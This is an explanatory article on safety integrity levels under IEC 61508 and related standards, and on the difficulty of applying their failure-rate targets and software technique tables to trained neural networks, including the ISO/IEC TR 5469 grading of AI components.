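# Safety integrity levels for AI systems and the formal definition of safety concepts

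## What a safety integrity level is

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades for the dependability of a function that protects people from a dangerous machine or process. SIL 1 is the lowest grade and SIL 4 the highest. The grades come from IEC 61508, a standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. The chemical, railway, nuclear power and machine-building industries use it directly or through their own standards based on it. Each level sets a target failure rate and prescribes how the system must be built. Both requirements become hard to apply when the system contains a learned component, meaning one whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules.

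### One machine with one hazard

In the introductory guide to its standard, IEC (2004) describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When an operator lifts the cover to clean the blade, a switch cuts power to the motor and applies a brake, so that the blade stops before it can injure anyone. The switch, the circuit and the brake provide functional safety, which is the part of a system's safety that depends on its protective functions working correctly. A heat sensor that turns off an overheating motor also provides functional safety, but heat-resistant insulation does not, even though it guards against the same danger.

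IEC 61508 has its own terms for such a case, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, reproduces them. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the turning blade. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm, such as someone opening the cover while the blade turns. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there with respect to one specific hazardous event.

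In the 2010 edition, harm covers physical injury, damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. The 2004 guide's definition was narrower, counting damage to property or the environment only if it led to human injury. Under either definition, a false statement or an unfair decision is a harm only if it leads to injury or damage.

Engineers specify the blade's safety function in two steps. First, a hazard analysis determines what the function has to do. In the guide's example, the brake must act before anyone can lift the cover more than 5 mm, and the blade must stop within one second. Then a risk assessment determines how dependable the function has to be, based on the possible injury (an amputated hand or a bruise) and how often people lift the cover (many times a day or less than once a month). The result in the guide's example is SIL 2. An inspector can check whether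 the function worked on any given occasion by measuring how far the cover was lifted before the brake acted and how long the blade took to stop.

The level applies to everything the function needs to work, from the switch through the wiring to the motor and brake. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, stresses that a SIL always belongs to a specific safety function and not to the system that carries it out. Manufacturers sell components with "SIL certificates", but a certificate for a sensor, for example, means only that designers may use the sensor in a function of that level.

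### The four levels

The blade interlock may act many times a day, and an emergency shutdown valve perhaps once in a decade, so IEC 61508 uses two measures. For a function that faces at most about one demand a year (low-demand mode), the measure is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average probability that the function fails when needed. For a function that is used more often (high-demand mode) or runs all the time as part of normal operation (continuous mode), the measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH). Both measures exclude safe failures, such as an interlock stopping the blade for no reason.

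| Level | PFD (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) | The hourly rate as years between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 |

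Each step up the scale cuts the permitted failures by a factor of ten. The two measures agree at one demand a year, which is where low-demand mode ends. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) approximates a year as 10,000 hours. A function with a PFD of 0.0001 and one demand a year fails once in 10,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which is the upper limit of SIL 4 on both measures.

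A function that needs less than SIL 1 falls outside the standard. Lundteigen reports that some industries rule out SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate a system that dependable, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

### From a tolerable frequency to a level

The required PFD depends on how often an accident would happen without the safety function and how often people are prepared to let it happen. In the simplest form of the calculation, given in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025), the frequency of the hazardous event equals the frequency of its trigger multiplied by the probability that each layer of protection fails. If the result is above the tolerable frequency, a new safety function is needed, and its required PFD is the tolerable frequency divided by that result.

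Take a chemical reactor whose pressure would exceed the vessel's limit once in ten years if nothing intervened, or 0.1 times a year. Suppose the operator has set the tolerable frequency at 5 in 100,000 years, which is 0.00005 a year. Then

PFD = 0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005.

The shutdown function may fail once in 2,000 demands, a probability of 0.0005. This lies between 0.0001 and 0.001, so the function must meet SIL 3. Engineers call the 2,000 the risk reduction factor. With one demand every ten years, an unprotected overpressure would occur about once in 20,000 years.

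The result is only as accurate as the estimate of 0.1. That figure often comes from a company's standard values, which are based on expert judgement and operating experience. If the pressure actually rose too high once a year, the same tolerable frequency would require a PFD of 0.00005, and the function would move up to SIL 4.

Designers can also divide the required risk reduction between several protections. Lundteigen's tank example, with the same risk reduction factor of 2,000, divides it between an electronic function with a PFD of 0.01 and a different type of safety system that fails at most one time in twenty. The electronic function then needs only SIL 2. (A PFD of exactly 0.01 is on the border with SIL 1, and Lundteigen takes the stricter level.) Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the protections fail independently. If one blocked pipe could disable both, the product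 understates the chance that both fail, and Jahanian recommends fault tree analysis, which traces how combinations of basic failures lead to the event.

### A rate for the hardware, methods for the software

A probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0005 is far too small for one plant to confirm from its own operating record. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts, and the calculation covers only random hardware failures.

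A random failure occurs at an unpredictable time, typically through hardware wear. For example, nobody can predict which relay's contacts will weld shut or when, but a large population of relays fails this way at a stable rate. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design error, and only a change to the design, process or procedures removes it. If a programmer enters 50 mm where the blade's specification has 5 mm, every copy of the machine has the fault. Replacing parts or adding a second controller that runs the same program does not correct it.

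The boundary between random and systematic failure is less clean than the definitions suggest. IEC 61508 ties random hardware failure to degradation of the hardware. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objected that this looks incomplete, since stray photons can alter a bit in memory at a random moment even if nothing has worn out. The distinction still holds in practice because it concerns what engineers can quantify. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, explains that an individual random failure is unpredictable but the rate of such failures may be predictable, which permits a probability calculation. A design error has no comparable rate. It produces a failure every time its triggering conditions arise, and if the designers had known those conditions, they would have corrected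 the error.

For hardware, the designer adds up the failure rates of the parts. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a Siemens example of an emergency stop rated SIL 3. The safety controller contributes 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, its input module 1 × 10⁻⁹ and its output module 2 × 10⁻⁹, for a total of 5 × 10⁻⁹. The rates for the stop button and the contactors that cut the power are then added. The controller and its modules alone would fall within the hourly band for SIL 4, but a low failure rate is not enough to earn a level, and the scale that machine builders use ends at SIL 3.

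IEC 61508 also sets a minimum amount of redundancy, regardless of the calculated result. According to Lundteigen, this rule keeps designers who start from optimistic failure rates from building something too simple. The minimum depends on how well engineers know the device and on what share of its failures are safe or promptly detected. In one of Lundteigen's SIL 2 examples, a valve with well-known failure modes needs no backup, even though that share is only 62 percent. A pressure transmitter whose failure modes are less completely known needs a second transmitter, even though its share is 85 percent. Controllers and most "smart" sensors fall into the same category as the transmitter because their software makes it impossible to list every way they can fail.

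For software, IEC 61508 lists techniques for writing and checking programs rather than setting a failure rate, and its recommendations are stronger at higher levels. For instance, it highly recommends automated checking of error-prone code at SIL 3 and SIL 4 but makes no recommendation at lower levels.

Before the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays, and engineers concentrated on random hardware failures. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they were fit for safety work, partly because a software fault could stay hidden for years until a particular operating condition triggered it. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, as software took over more safety functions, attention shifted to the systematic failures that people introduce during design and development. No usable rate was available for these failures, so the standard grades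 the effort made to avoid them.

A SIL 3 claim therefore has two parts, a failure figure for the hardware and a set of prescribed techniques for controlling systematic faults. No calculation shows that a program written with the SIL 3 techniques will fail less than once in a thousand demands. According to Lundteigen, the techniques are meant to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible compared with the hardware figure. Engineers judge whether they do so from long experience with programs that people specify, write and review line by line.

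### Cars and aircraft

ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, defines Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL) from A, the lowest, to D. Analysts determine the level by rating each hazard for the severity of the possible injuries, exposure (how much of the time the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and controllability (how likely a typical driver is to prevent the injury). Loss of braking on all wheels is ASIL D, and loss of braking on the rear wheels alone is ASIL C. Headlights are typically ASIL B and tail lights ASIL A. A grade below ASIL A, called QM (quality management), applies where ordinary quality control is enough. The method resembles the risk graph, which Jahanian describes as a common qualitative way of choosing a SIL from ratings for consequence, exposure, the possibility of avoiding the hazard and the probability of the event.

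Aviation uses design assurance levels from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic. A companion standard, DO-178C, lists what software developers must achieve at each level. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) puts the numerical targets at 10⁻⁷ failures per flight hour for the aircraft and below 10⁻⁹ for each key component.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares the scales by approximate hourly failure rate, with the top automotive level slightly less demanding than its counterparts. Such comparisons are rough, and ISO 26262 contains no official conversion to SIL. Commercial publications usually pair ASIL D with SIL 3, but they disagree on whether it matches aviation's level A, level B, or something in between. One reason is that the scales measure different things. A SIL is a target for a protective function, while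 an ASIL or a design assurance level starts from the severity of the hazard. The worst cases also differ, since ASIL D has to cover at most a loaded passenger van and level A a large aircraft full of fuel and people. Only the automotive scale includes controllability, which gives credit for a competent driver, so a driverless car loses that credit.

### Two questions about learned components

Braband and Schäbe, in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), point out that analysts treat the control system as a black box when they determine its SIL, so the usual methods also apply to AI systems. Only the rules for assessing whether an AI system meets its level may have to change. A nursing robot that gives medicine or carries patients would need a level, as would an autonomous driving system, but a driver aid that a human can always override normally would not.

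Meeting a SIL is harder. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, contrasts the SIL bands with the 80 to 99 percent accuracy that AI models typically aim for. Accuracy is measured per input and a SIL in dangerous failures per hour, but the model falls far short even after conversion. An image classifier that is right 99 percent of the time and judges one image a second makes 36 errors an hour. Even if only one in a thousand of those errors were dangerous, the rate would be thousands of times too high for SIL 1. The software part of the standard offers no easy way around this, because its techniques assume a written specification, and developers of learned components work mainly from data. The first question is therefore whether a learned component can achieve a SIL at all, and on what evidence.

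The second question is whether anyone can define failure for a learned component precisely enough to test, while preserving what people mean by the words in the requirement. For the blade, the figures of 5 mm and one second define a failure. The requirements that a car keep a "safe distance" or that a chatbot not deceive its users include no such figures, so failures can't be counted until someone defines those terms.

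## Why the software rules do not fit learned components

Under IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, developers specify what the software must do, design a program that meets the specification, write and review the code, test each module and then the assembled program, and validate the result against the specification. An assessor's checklist from The 61508 Association (2023) starts before the specification, with evidence of a software development plan at every SIL. For most steps, the standard's tables list techniques and grade each one for each SIL, from highly recommended to not recommended.

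Each step depends on the one before it. Reviewers check the design against the specification and the code against the design, so an assessor can trace a piece of the program back to the hazard it guards against.

A neural network, the usual kind of learned component in this debate, passes its input, such as a camera image, through layers of simple arithmetic. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called parameters, until the outputs for a set of example images are close to the right answers. A large network has millions of parameters, and unlike conventional code, they are not written by anyone.

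### From specification to test

The specification for a network that detects pedestrians in front of a car should state the correct output for each image. That would require a rule separating every image that contains a pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair, from every image that does not, and nobody has such a rule. Developers instead collect labelled images and choose a loss function, a formula that scores the network's errors during training. Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, treats this choice of data and loss function as a replacement for the specification.

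A training set is a poor replacement for a specification, as Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. A specification covers every possible input, even if there are infinitely many, while a training set covers only its own examples, which may not represent the rest. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the set may contain few of them. Training also does not count as verification, because the algorithm fits the network to those same examples.

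Developers can sometimes write at least a partial specification for a learned component. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) suggests rules such as "a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall", which would filter out some false detections. TR 5469 cites sensor standards that define person detection, for any sensor technology, as a certain number of pixels or measurements returning a value within a tolerance. It also describes a warehouse robot whose network estimates distances from camera images. Developers can check those estimates with a tape measure, but they have no instrument that can determine whether an object is a pedestrian.

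The design step has no real counterpart either. In a conventional design, engineers assign each hazard one or more countermeasures and try to keep these from interfering with each other so that they can check each one separately. A network has no separate module for detecting wheelchair users. If it misses them, developers can add pictures of them and retrain it, but this may change any of the parameters and make the new version worse at recognising cyclists. TR 5469 calls this non-separability. Salay and colleagues add that training twice on the same data can produce two quite different networks, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

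Code review suffers most. A reviewer can read the program that runs the network, but it consists of general-purpose arithmetic that could equally be used to recognise other objects, such as cats. The parameters make it a pedestrian detector, and a reviewer cannot tell whether a value of 0.37 should have been 0.41. Being unable to review the logic is a loss even where no specification exists. Salay and Czarnecki point out that everyone is an expert on what pedestrians look like, so a reviewer could spot bad logic in a detector if the logic were readable.

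Under IEC 61508-3, tests should cover more of the program as the SIL rises. The standard highly recommends that tests enter every routine at every SIL, execute every statement from SIL 2 upwards and take every branch from SIL 3. At SIL 4, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

These measures work because an ordinary program is partly structured like the problem it solves. If the specification treats an open cover as a special case, the program probably has a branch for it, and a tester who sees that no test took that branch has found an untested case. Deep neural networks typically have no branching statements, so one photograph of an empty road can run nearly every line of the program. Testers then can't tell from the coverage figure whether the network has been tested on pedestrians. They can still show it more images and count its errors,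 but they have no comparable way of knowing which cases they have missed.

The network can also become less reliable after release if a replacement camera has different characteristics or the lighting differs from that in the training images. IEC 61508-3 requires developers to analyse the impact of software modifications and repeat the affected checks, but in these cases nobody has modified the software.

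### Which techniques survive

Annex A of TR 5469 reviews the technique tables of IEC 61508-3 row by row. It covers only AI elements that can comply with existing functional safety standards, but still finds many techniques hard to apply to a trained model.

| Technique | Libraries and other supporting code | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of programming language, coding standards | Applicable | Very difficult |
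| Code analysis without running the program | Applicable | Possible for the code that describes the model, but less informative |
| Structural test coverage | Applicable | As above, and the range of inputs is hard to cover |
| Limits on module size | Applicable | Developers limit parameters, nodes or layers instead of lines of code |
| Black-box and performance testing | Applicable | Applicable |
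| Probabilistic testing | Applicable | Applicable, with a target probability and a carefully specified test set |

Formal proof is possible for parts of an AI application but hardly for the whole. Developers usually train networks with commercial tools that have no safety certificate, but certified tools exist for converting a trained network into the form that runs on the machine. Hardware raises few new problems, since a processor that runs a network suffers the same random failures as any other and engineers can use the existing fault models. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) adds that conventional standards can also cover the learning algorithm. The existing rules therefore cover almost everything except the learned parameters.

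This division between ordinary code and learned model does not hold for every system. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects that TR 5469 assumes a conventional algorithm that consults a model and produces an output such as a prediction. NASA has flown aircraft in which a neural network helped turn the pilot's inputs into engine or control-surface commands, and in one of them the network kept learning during flight. In these aircraft, the part that would correspond to the conventional algorithm is itself learned.

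Six years before TR 5469, Salay and Czarnecki quantified the same problem for cars. They went through the 83 software methods in ISO 26262 and assessed which verification and testing methods remain usable when the specification is missing or nobody can interpret the implementation. They weighted highly recommended methods twice as much as recommended ones and averaged the scores over the four automotive levels.

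Without a specification, 50 percent of the verification methods and 52 percent of the testing methods still applied. With a specification but an uninterpretable implementation, 26 percent of the verification methods and 97 percent of the testing methods still applied. Salay and Czarnecki did not score the two problems together, although a pedestrian detector normally has both. A method that applies despite both problems must also apply despite either one alone, so at most 26 percent of the verification methods and 52 percent of the testing methods would still apply.

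These percentages measure how much of the rulebook applies, and a method that applies may still find few faults. In 2017, Salay and colleagues sorted the techniques for individual components into those that work as they stand, those that need adapting and those that make no sense for a network. The last group includes a ban on using one variable name for several purposes. Dropping that ban does a network no harm, but being unable to inspect the decision logic is a serious loss.

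### The entry on artificial intelligence

IEC 61508-3 mentions artificial intelligence in Table A.2, which covers software architecture. The 2010 edition marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Developers may still use a technique that is marked as not recommended if they can justify it to the assessor.

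Some engineers read the row as applying to AI in general. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the blog of the chip maker Analog Devices, concludes that the standard does not recommend any use of AI above SIL 1.

Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, read this row more narrowly in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. They note that the standard describes the technique as using AI to forecast faults, correct them, and support maintenance and supervision. The next row of the table, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same marking at the same levels. They take both rows to concern a control system that rearranges itself after a fault and so becomes unpredictable just when something has gone wrong. On that reading, neither row applies to a network that detects obstacles as its ordinary job from the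 first day of operation.

The wording supports their narrower reading. The description mentions rules that developers might derive directly from the specification and check against it, which fits an expert system with hand-written rules much better than a network trained on examples. TR 5469 connects the neighbouring row to machine learning, but its example is a robot whose parameters change as it learns in use. The narrower reading removes an apparent prohibition on networks with fixed parameters, but it does not by itself permit them, because all the other tables still apply. Braband and Schäbe accept that the behaviour must be predictable, but argue that statistical predictability can be enough if the network's errors count towards the permitted rate of dangerous failures.

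A third edition of IEC 61508 will change how the standard treats AI. According to IEC (2026), the edition is still in development, and voting on its software part closed on 13 November 2026. The draft of Part 1 that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment replaces the general term "artificial intelligence" with classes of software technology. The draft applies to class I, which existing methods can handle, and class II, which needs further measures, but in both cases only in combination with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. That document is also unfinished. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on a draft of its third part, which covers examples of application, closed in April 2026.

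The new software part also contains an annex on "data driven systems". The 2010 edition used that phrase for ordinary programs that engineers configure with data tables, so readers can't tell from the title alone whether the annex contains rules for machine learning.

### Whether the techniques ever delivered the failure rate

All of this assumes the techniques work for conventional software. According to Salay and Czarnecki, ISO 26262 assumes that enough rigour in development reduces the risk from software failures to an acceptable level.

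The consultant Felix Redmill challenged that assumption in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000). Following the process for a level does not necessarily produce a system that achieves the level's failure rate, and even if it did, nobody could prove it. When a customer orders a SIL 3 system, developers commonly follow the SIL 3 process and conclude that the system is SIL 3. Redmill warns that they may conclude only that the evidence is of the kind appropriate to SIL 3. Such evidence raises confidence in the system, but it is usually too weak to show that the system meets the requirement.

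Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, tested the link on a real project that had followed a SIL 1 process. The calculation rests on a worst-case argument about faults that survive testing. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ. The chance that it stays hidden during T hours of realistic testing is e^(−λT), where e is about 2.718. If it stays hidden, it adds λ to the failure rate in use, so its expected contribution is λe^(−λT). A fault with a high λ almost certainly shows up in testing, and one with a low λ does little harm afterwards. The worst case lies between them, at λ = 1/T, where the contribution is 1/(eT). For N faults, with developers fixing each one as soon as it causes a failure,

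failure rate ≤ N ÷ (eT).

The program had 200,000 lines of new code. Developers had found 800 faults in it, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated from the trend that one or two dangerous faults remained. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the formula gave a worst case of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. Bishop argues that the true rate is at best about ten times better than the worst case, which would still leave the program well short of SIL 1.

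The equipment then ran in use for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which is consistent with the estimate but far too short to establish SIL 1. The system was still acceptable because other protections limited the consequences of a failure. The data come from a single project, although Bishop describes them as fairly typical of SIL 1 developments.

Bishop argues more generally that a list of techniques cannot correspond to one failure rate if the list is the same for programs of any length. If good commercial practice leaves three faults per thousand lines, the same techniques leave three faults in a program of a thousand lines and 3,000 in a program of a million.

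Thomas (2003), in *Issues in Safety Assurance*, goes further and calls for abolishing SILs. Thomas cites an analysis of aircraft software by German and Mooney, who found no significant difference in defects between code written to level A, the most demanding, and code written to level B. The programming language appeared to matter more. Code in C had one defect in every 6 to 60 lines, while code in SPARK, a language designed for checking, had one in every 250. The analysts judged that about one percent of the defects had safety implications. The result counts against the idea that each step up the scale brings a predictable improvement, but since A and B are neighbouring levels, it doesn't show whether the top of the scale produces better code than the bottom.

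One defence of the technique lists is that there is no better alternative. Nobody can measure very low failure rates directly before a system enters service, and each technique at least targets a known way in which faults arise or escape notice. Redmill describes the choice of techniques as a set of value judgements, but does not propose abandoning them and considers SILs useful to people who understand their limits. Bishop's theory also gives some support for stricter requirements at higher levels. With testing time fixed, moving from SIL 1 to SIL 4 means cutting the expected number of dangerous faults by a factor of 1,000, which clearly requires more rigour, even if nobody can tell how much is enough. In *The Safety Integrity Levels of IEC 61508 and a Revised Proposal*, Hennell, Woodcock and Woodward tried to base the choice of verification techniques for each level on reasoned argument.

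Bishop also wanted a separate name for the grade of the software, so that nobody would confuse it with the failure rate of the safety function. The standard now calls this grade systematic capability. It runs from SC 1 to SC 4 and expresses confidence that an element is sufficiently free of systematic faults for use at the corresponding SIL. The third edition distinguishes it more clearly from the SIL, which makes it harder to mistakenly infer a failure rate from the software's grade but does not provide the missing evidence for that inference.

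### Which case the objection weakens

Redmill's objection removes one argument against learned components. If following the SIL 3 techniques never showed that a program fails less than once in a thousand demands, then not following them does not show that a network fails more often. An assessor who rejects a network only because it lacks a meaningful coverage figure is assuming a link between coverage and failure rate that nobody has demonstrated.

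However, the objection gives no reason to trust the network. A reviewer can compare a conventional program with its specification and find the 50 mm that should have been 5 mm, and engineers have decades of experience with programs built and checked this way. Reviewers cannot make that comparison for a pedestrian detector, and engineers have less experience with such systems. A network also usually gets some of its test images wrong, so its developers cannot treat systematic faults as negligible, as they might for a small, well-reviewed program.

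The problem lies more with using technique tables as proof that software has reached a level than with the level itself. The level can still serve as a target, because analysts derive it from the hazard without looking inside the system. Thomas would accept only an independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing as evidence that software meets such a target, and would make any exception explicit. That rule would treat conventional and learned software alike, and developers of learned components already routinely measure error rates. But Thomas estimates that even heroic amounts of testing are unlikely to demonstrate a rate better than 10⁻⁴ failures per hour with 99 percent confidence, and that rate is ten times the maximum for SIL 1.

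## Schemes that grade AI components

An assessor who cannot apply the technique tables to a neural network must still decide how much evidence to demand for it. Standards bodies and researchers have proposed several schemes for grading AI components to guide that decision. Some grade the hazard, as a SIL does, and others grade the AI's role in the system or how well engineers can check the technology.

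ISO/IEC TR 5469 grades an AI component's role and its technology. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a note from the German occupational safety body KAN, describes the draft as the first document to set out principles for developing and examining AI-based safety functions. As a technical report, TR 5469 informs engineers but sets no requirements, and it presents its grading scheme only as an example.

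### What the AI does: usage levels

A metal press closes with enough force to crush a hand. Suppose a camera watches the opening, a neural network decides whether the picture contains a hand, and the controller stops the press if it does. The factory could also use AI less directly. TR 5469 sorts uses of AI like these into six usage levels, and the last column of this table applies them to the press.

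| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the press |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety-related system, and the function that uses it can make decisions automatically | The network detects a hand and the press stops |
| A2 | Runs in the safety-related system, but the function that uses it cannot make decisions automatically | A network notices dirt on the camera lens and alerts a technician |
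| B1 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically | An AI tool helps write the program that stops the press |
| B2 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically | An AI tool helps write a program that reports brake wear |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly | A network slows the press when people approach, and a light curtain stops it if they reach in |
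| D | Is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because engineers have separated the two | A network on a separate computer counts finished parts |

The levels describe roles, and the same role can matter more in one system than in another. TR 5469 notes this for diagnostics at level A2. The press depends heavily on the alert about a dirty lens if nobody would otherwise learn of the problem, but much less if a technician also cleans the lens every morning.

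Level C covers AI that adds protection beyond what the machine needs, and AI that changes how often a safety function has to act. For example, if an AI controller for the chemical reactor described earlier let the pressure rise too high once a year instead of once in ten years, the shutdown function would have to meet SIL 4 instead of SIL 3, even though the AI has no part in that function.

### What engineers can check: technology classes

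The other half of the scheme sorts technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, the standards are also not enough, and engineers cannot identify additional requirements and methods that would achieve it.

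The class depends on more than the type of algorithm. Suppose a simple formula predicts brake wear from the number of strokes, the load and the temperature. If engineers choose its three coefficients by hand, they can review them like any other design decision, and the formula belongs in Class I. TR 5469 also allows Class I if an algorithm learned the coefficients from data but engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards. The millions of parameters in an image network are too complex for that check.

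Parts of a single component can also fall into different classes. The libraries that run a network are in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

To find out whether a model belongs in Class II, developers look at three stages: acquiring the data, learning from it, and producing outputs. For each stage, they list the properties the system needs, break these down into topics, look for methods that address each topic, and set criteria for accepting the results. They then combine the results into an argument that the risk is acceptable.

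An annex to TR 5469 does part of this for a car's camera network. One property it lists is "specifiability", which includes the question of how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image. One topic under this property is the labelling policy for the training data. In the annex's example, two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image pixel by pixel, and a third repeats the work for a random tenth of the data. The annex places the network in Class II because such methods are available for the listed properties.

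A Class II rating therefore depends heavily on how strictly developers judge their methods. Agreement between two annotators on the lane boundaries shows that the labels are consistent, but not that the network will find the lane in heavy rain. The annex's other example, a warehouse robot, requires performance measures for pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets, but gives no values that the network has to reach. Class II requires the methods to achieve the necessary risk reduction, and neither example shows that they do.

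The class also reflects current knowledge. If researchers found a reliable way to verify a network now in Class III, the network would move to Class II without being changed.

### The combined table

TR 5469 combines the two scales in a table with a row for each usage level. The rows for A1 to C have the same entries, so the table shrinks to this:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
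|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Apply an appropriate set of requirements | No suitable set of properties and methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Same | Same |

Most of the difficulty is in defining the "appropriate set of requirements" for Class II. Developers assemble this set themselves for their own application, starting from existing risk reduction concepts and adding methods from the literature that TR 5469 reviews. The set can be stricter at A1 than at C, but the table does not specify by how much.

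According to the table, no known set of properties and methods would reduce the risk sufficiently for Class III at levels A1 to C. This leaves a developer with no recognised way to justify the component, although a technical report can't ban it. A later clause suggests using statistics on a model's errors in the justification for both Class II and Class III technology. If such statistics were enough, the technology would have a known method and would no longer belong in Class III. The two passages are therefore consistent only if error statistics can support a justification but aren't sufficient on their own.

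The table's footnotes restrict AI at levels A1 to C to learning during development, and allow it to continue learning in use only at level D. This would exclude the NASA aircraft whose network kept learning in flight. The main text is less strict and recommends only that developers consider such systems very carefully before using them at the higher levels.

The table does not include SILs. According to TR 5469, the level of functional safety a system needs does not depend on whether it contains AI, so analysts still derive the SIL from the hazard. Developers know, for example, that the press camera must meet SIL 3 and that its network is in Class II, but they have no rule for how much more to do at SIL 3 than at SIL 1.

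The closest thing to such a rule is an annex that adapts measures from another guideline and sorts them into low, middle and high requirements. For test data, the low grade requires some examples of each major risk factor. The middle grade adds pairwise coverage, where every value of one attribute appears with every value of each other attribute. At the high grade, developers can set a stricter standard, such as covering all combinations of values for any three attributes.

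For the press camera, developers might choose five attributes: the type of glove, the lighting, the position of the hand, the object it holds and the amount of dirt on the lens. With four values each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Five attributes form ten pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so pairwise coverage requires images that cover all 160. Each image covers ten, one for each pair, so the developers need at least 16 images. Covering every combination of values for any three attributes means covering 640 combinations, which requires at least 64 images.

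A real test set would have many more images of each kind, but pairwise coverage could still miss a fault that appears only when a dark glove, dim light and a dirty lens occur together. The annex grades robustness similarly, from standard training precautions at the low grade, through training on deliberately misleading inputs, to formally checked training at the high grade. It does not match the three grades to SILs.

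*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation. Its designers determine the usage level first, then the technology class. They keep the safety function independent of the AI, so that a fault in the AI's input checks or in the monitoring of the AI cannot disable that function. The usage level is thus partly a design choice. If nobody can justify using a network at A1, designers may still be able to use it at C or D and leave the safety function to conventional equipment.

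### Integrity levels made for AI

Another approach is to keep the SIL and write new technique tables for AI. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops of the German ExamAI project, discusses this option. Each kind of AI would get its own development steps, and a table for each step would list the safety measures required at each SIL. The measures for a SIL 3 network would have to be as effective as the traditional measures for a SIL 3 program. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone can support such claims in practice.

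*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the SIL of the function for the complexity of the AI's task, which gives an AI-SIL. It assesses complexity by "input entropy", roughly how varied the inputs are, and "output non-determinism", roughly how far the input leaves the output undetermined. Developers use the AI-SIL to choose measures for building and verifying the component.

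In information theory, entropy measures how unpredictable something is. If N possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ N bits, so the 1,024 combinations for the press camera would have ten bits. In an enclosed booth with constant lighting and a lens that stays clean, only three of the five attributes would vary, leaving 64 combinations and six bits. Real images differ in far more ways, and nobody knows the probability of each possible image, so a rating for a vision task has to rely on judgement.

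Taking complexity into account makes sense. Recognising a hand in a well-lit booth is easier for a network than recognising pedestrians in city traffic, and developers can test a larger share of the situations that will arise. Both networks would get the same conventional SIL if their failures were equally dangerous. But once developers use an AI-SIL to select techniques, Bishop and Redmill's objection to ordinary SILs also applies, and a finer scale does not supply the missing evidence.

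### The press camera under both schemes

Suppose a manufacturer wants to put the same camera and network on two presses. The risk assessment requires SIL 3 for the stop function on the large press, which can sever a hand, and SIL 1 for the one on the small bench press, which can only bruise a finger.

An annex to TR 5469 rates the network in its warehouse robot example A1 and Class II. The example is similar to the press camera because ordinary software checks the network's distance estimates and stops the robot if anything is too close. The camera would get the same rating on either machine, provided that its developers can find suitable methods for each property it needs. They would have to specify what counts as a hand (in a glove, holding a tool, half hidden by the metal sheet) and deal with changes such as a new lamp or oil on the lens.

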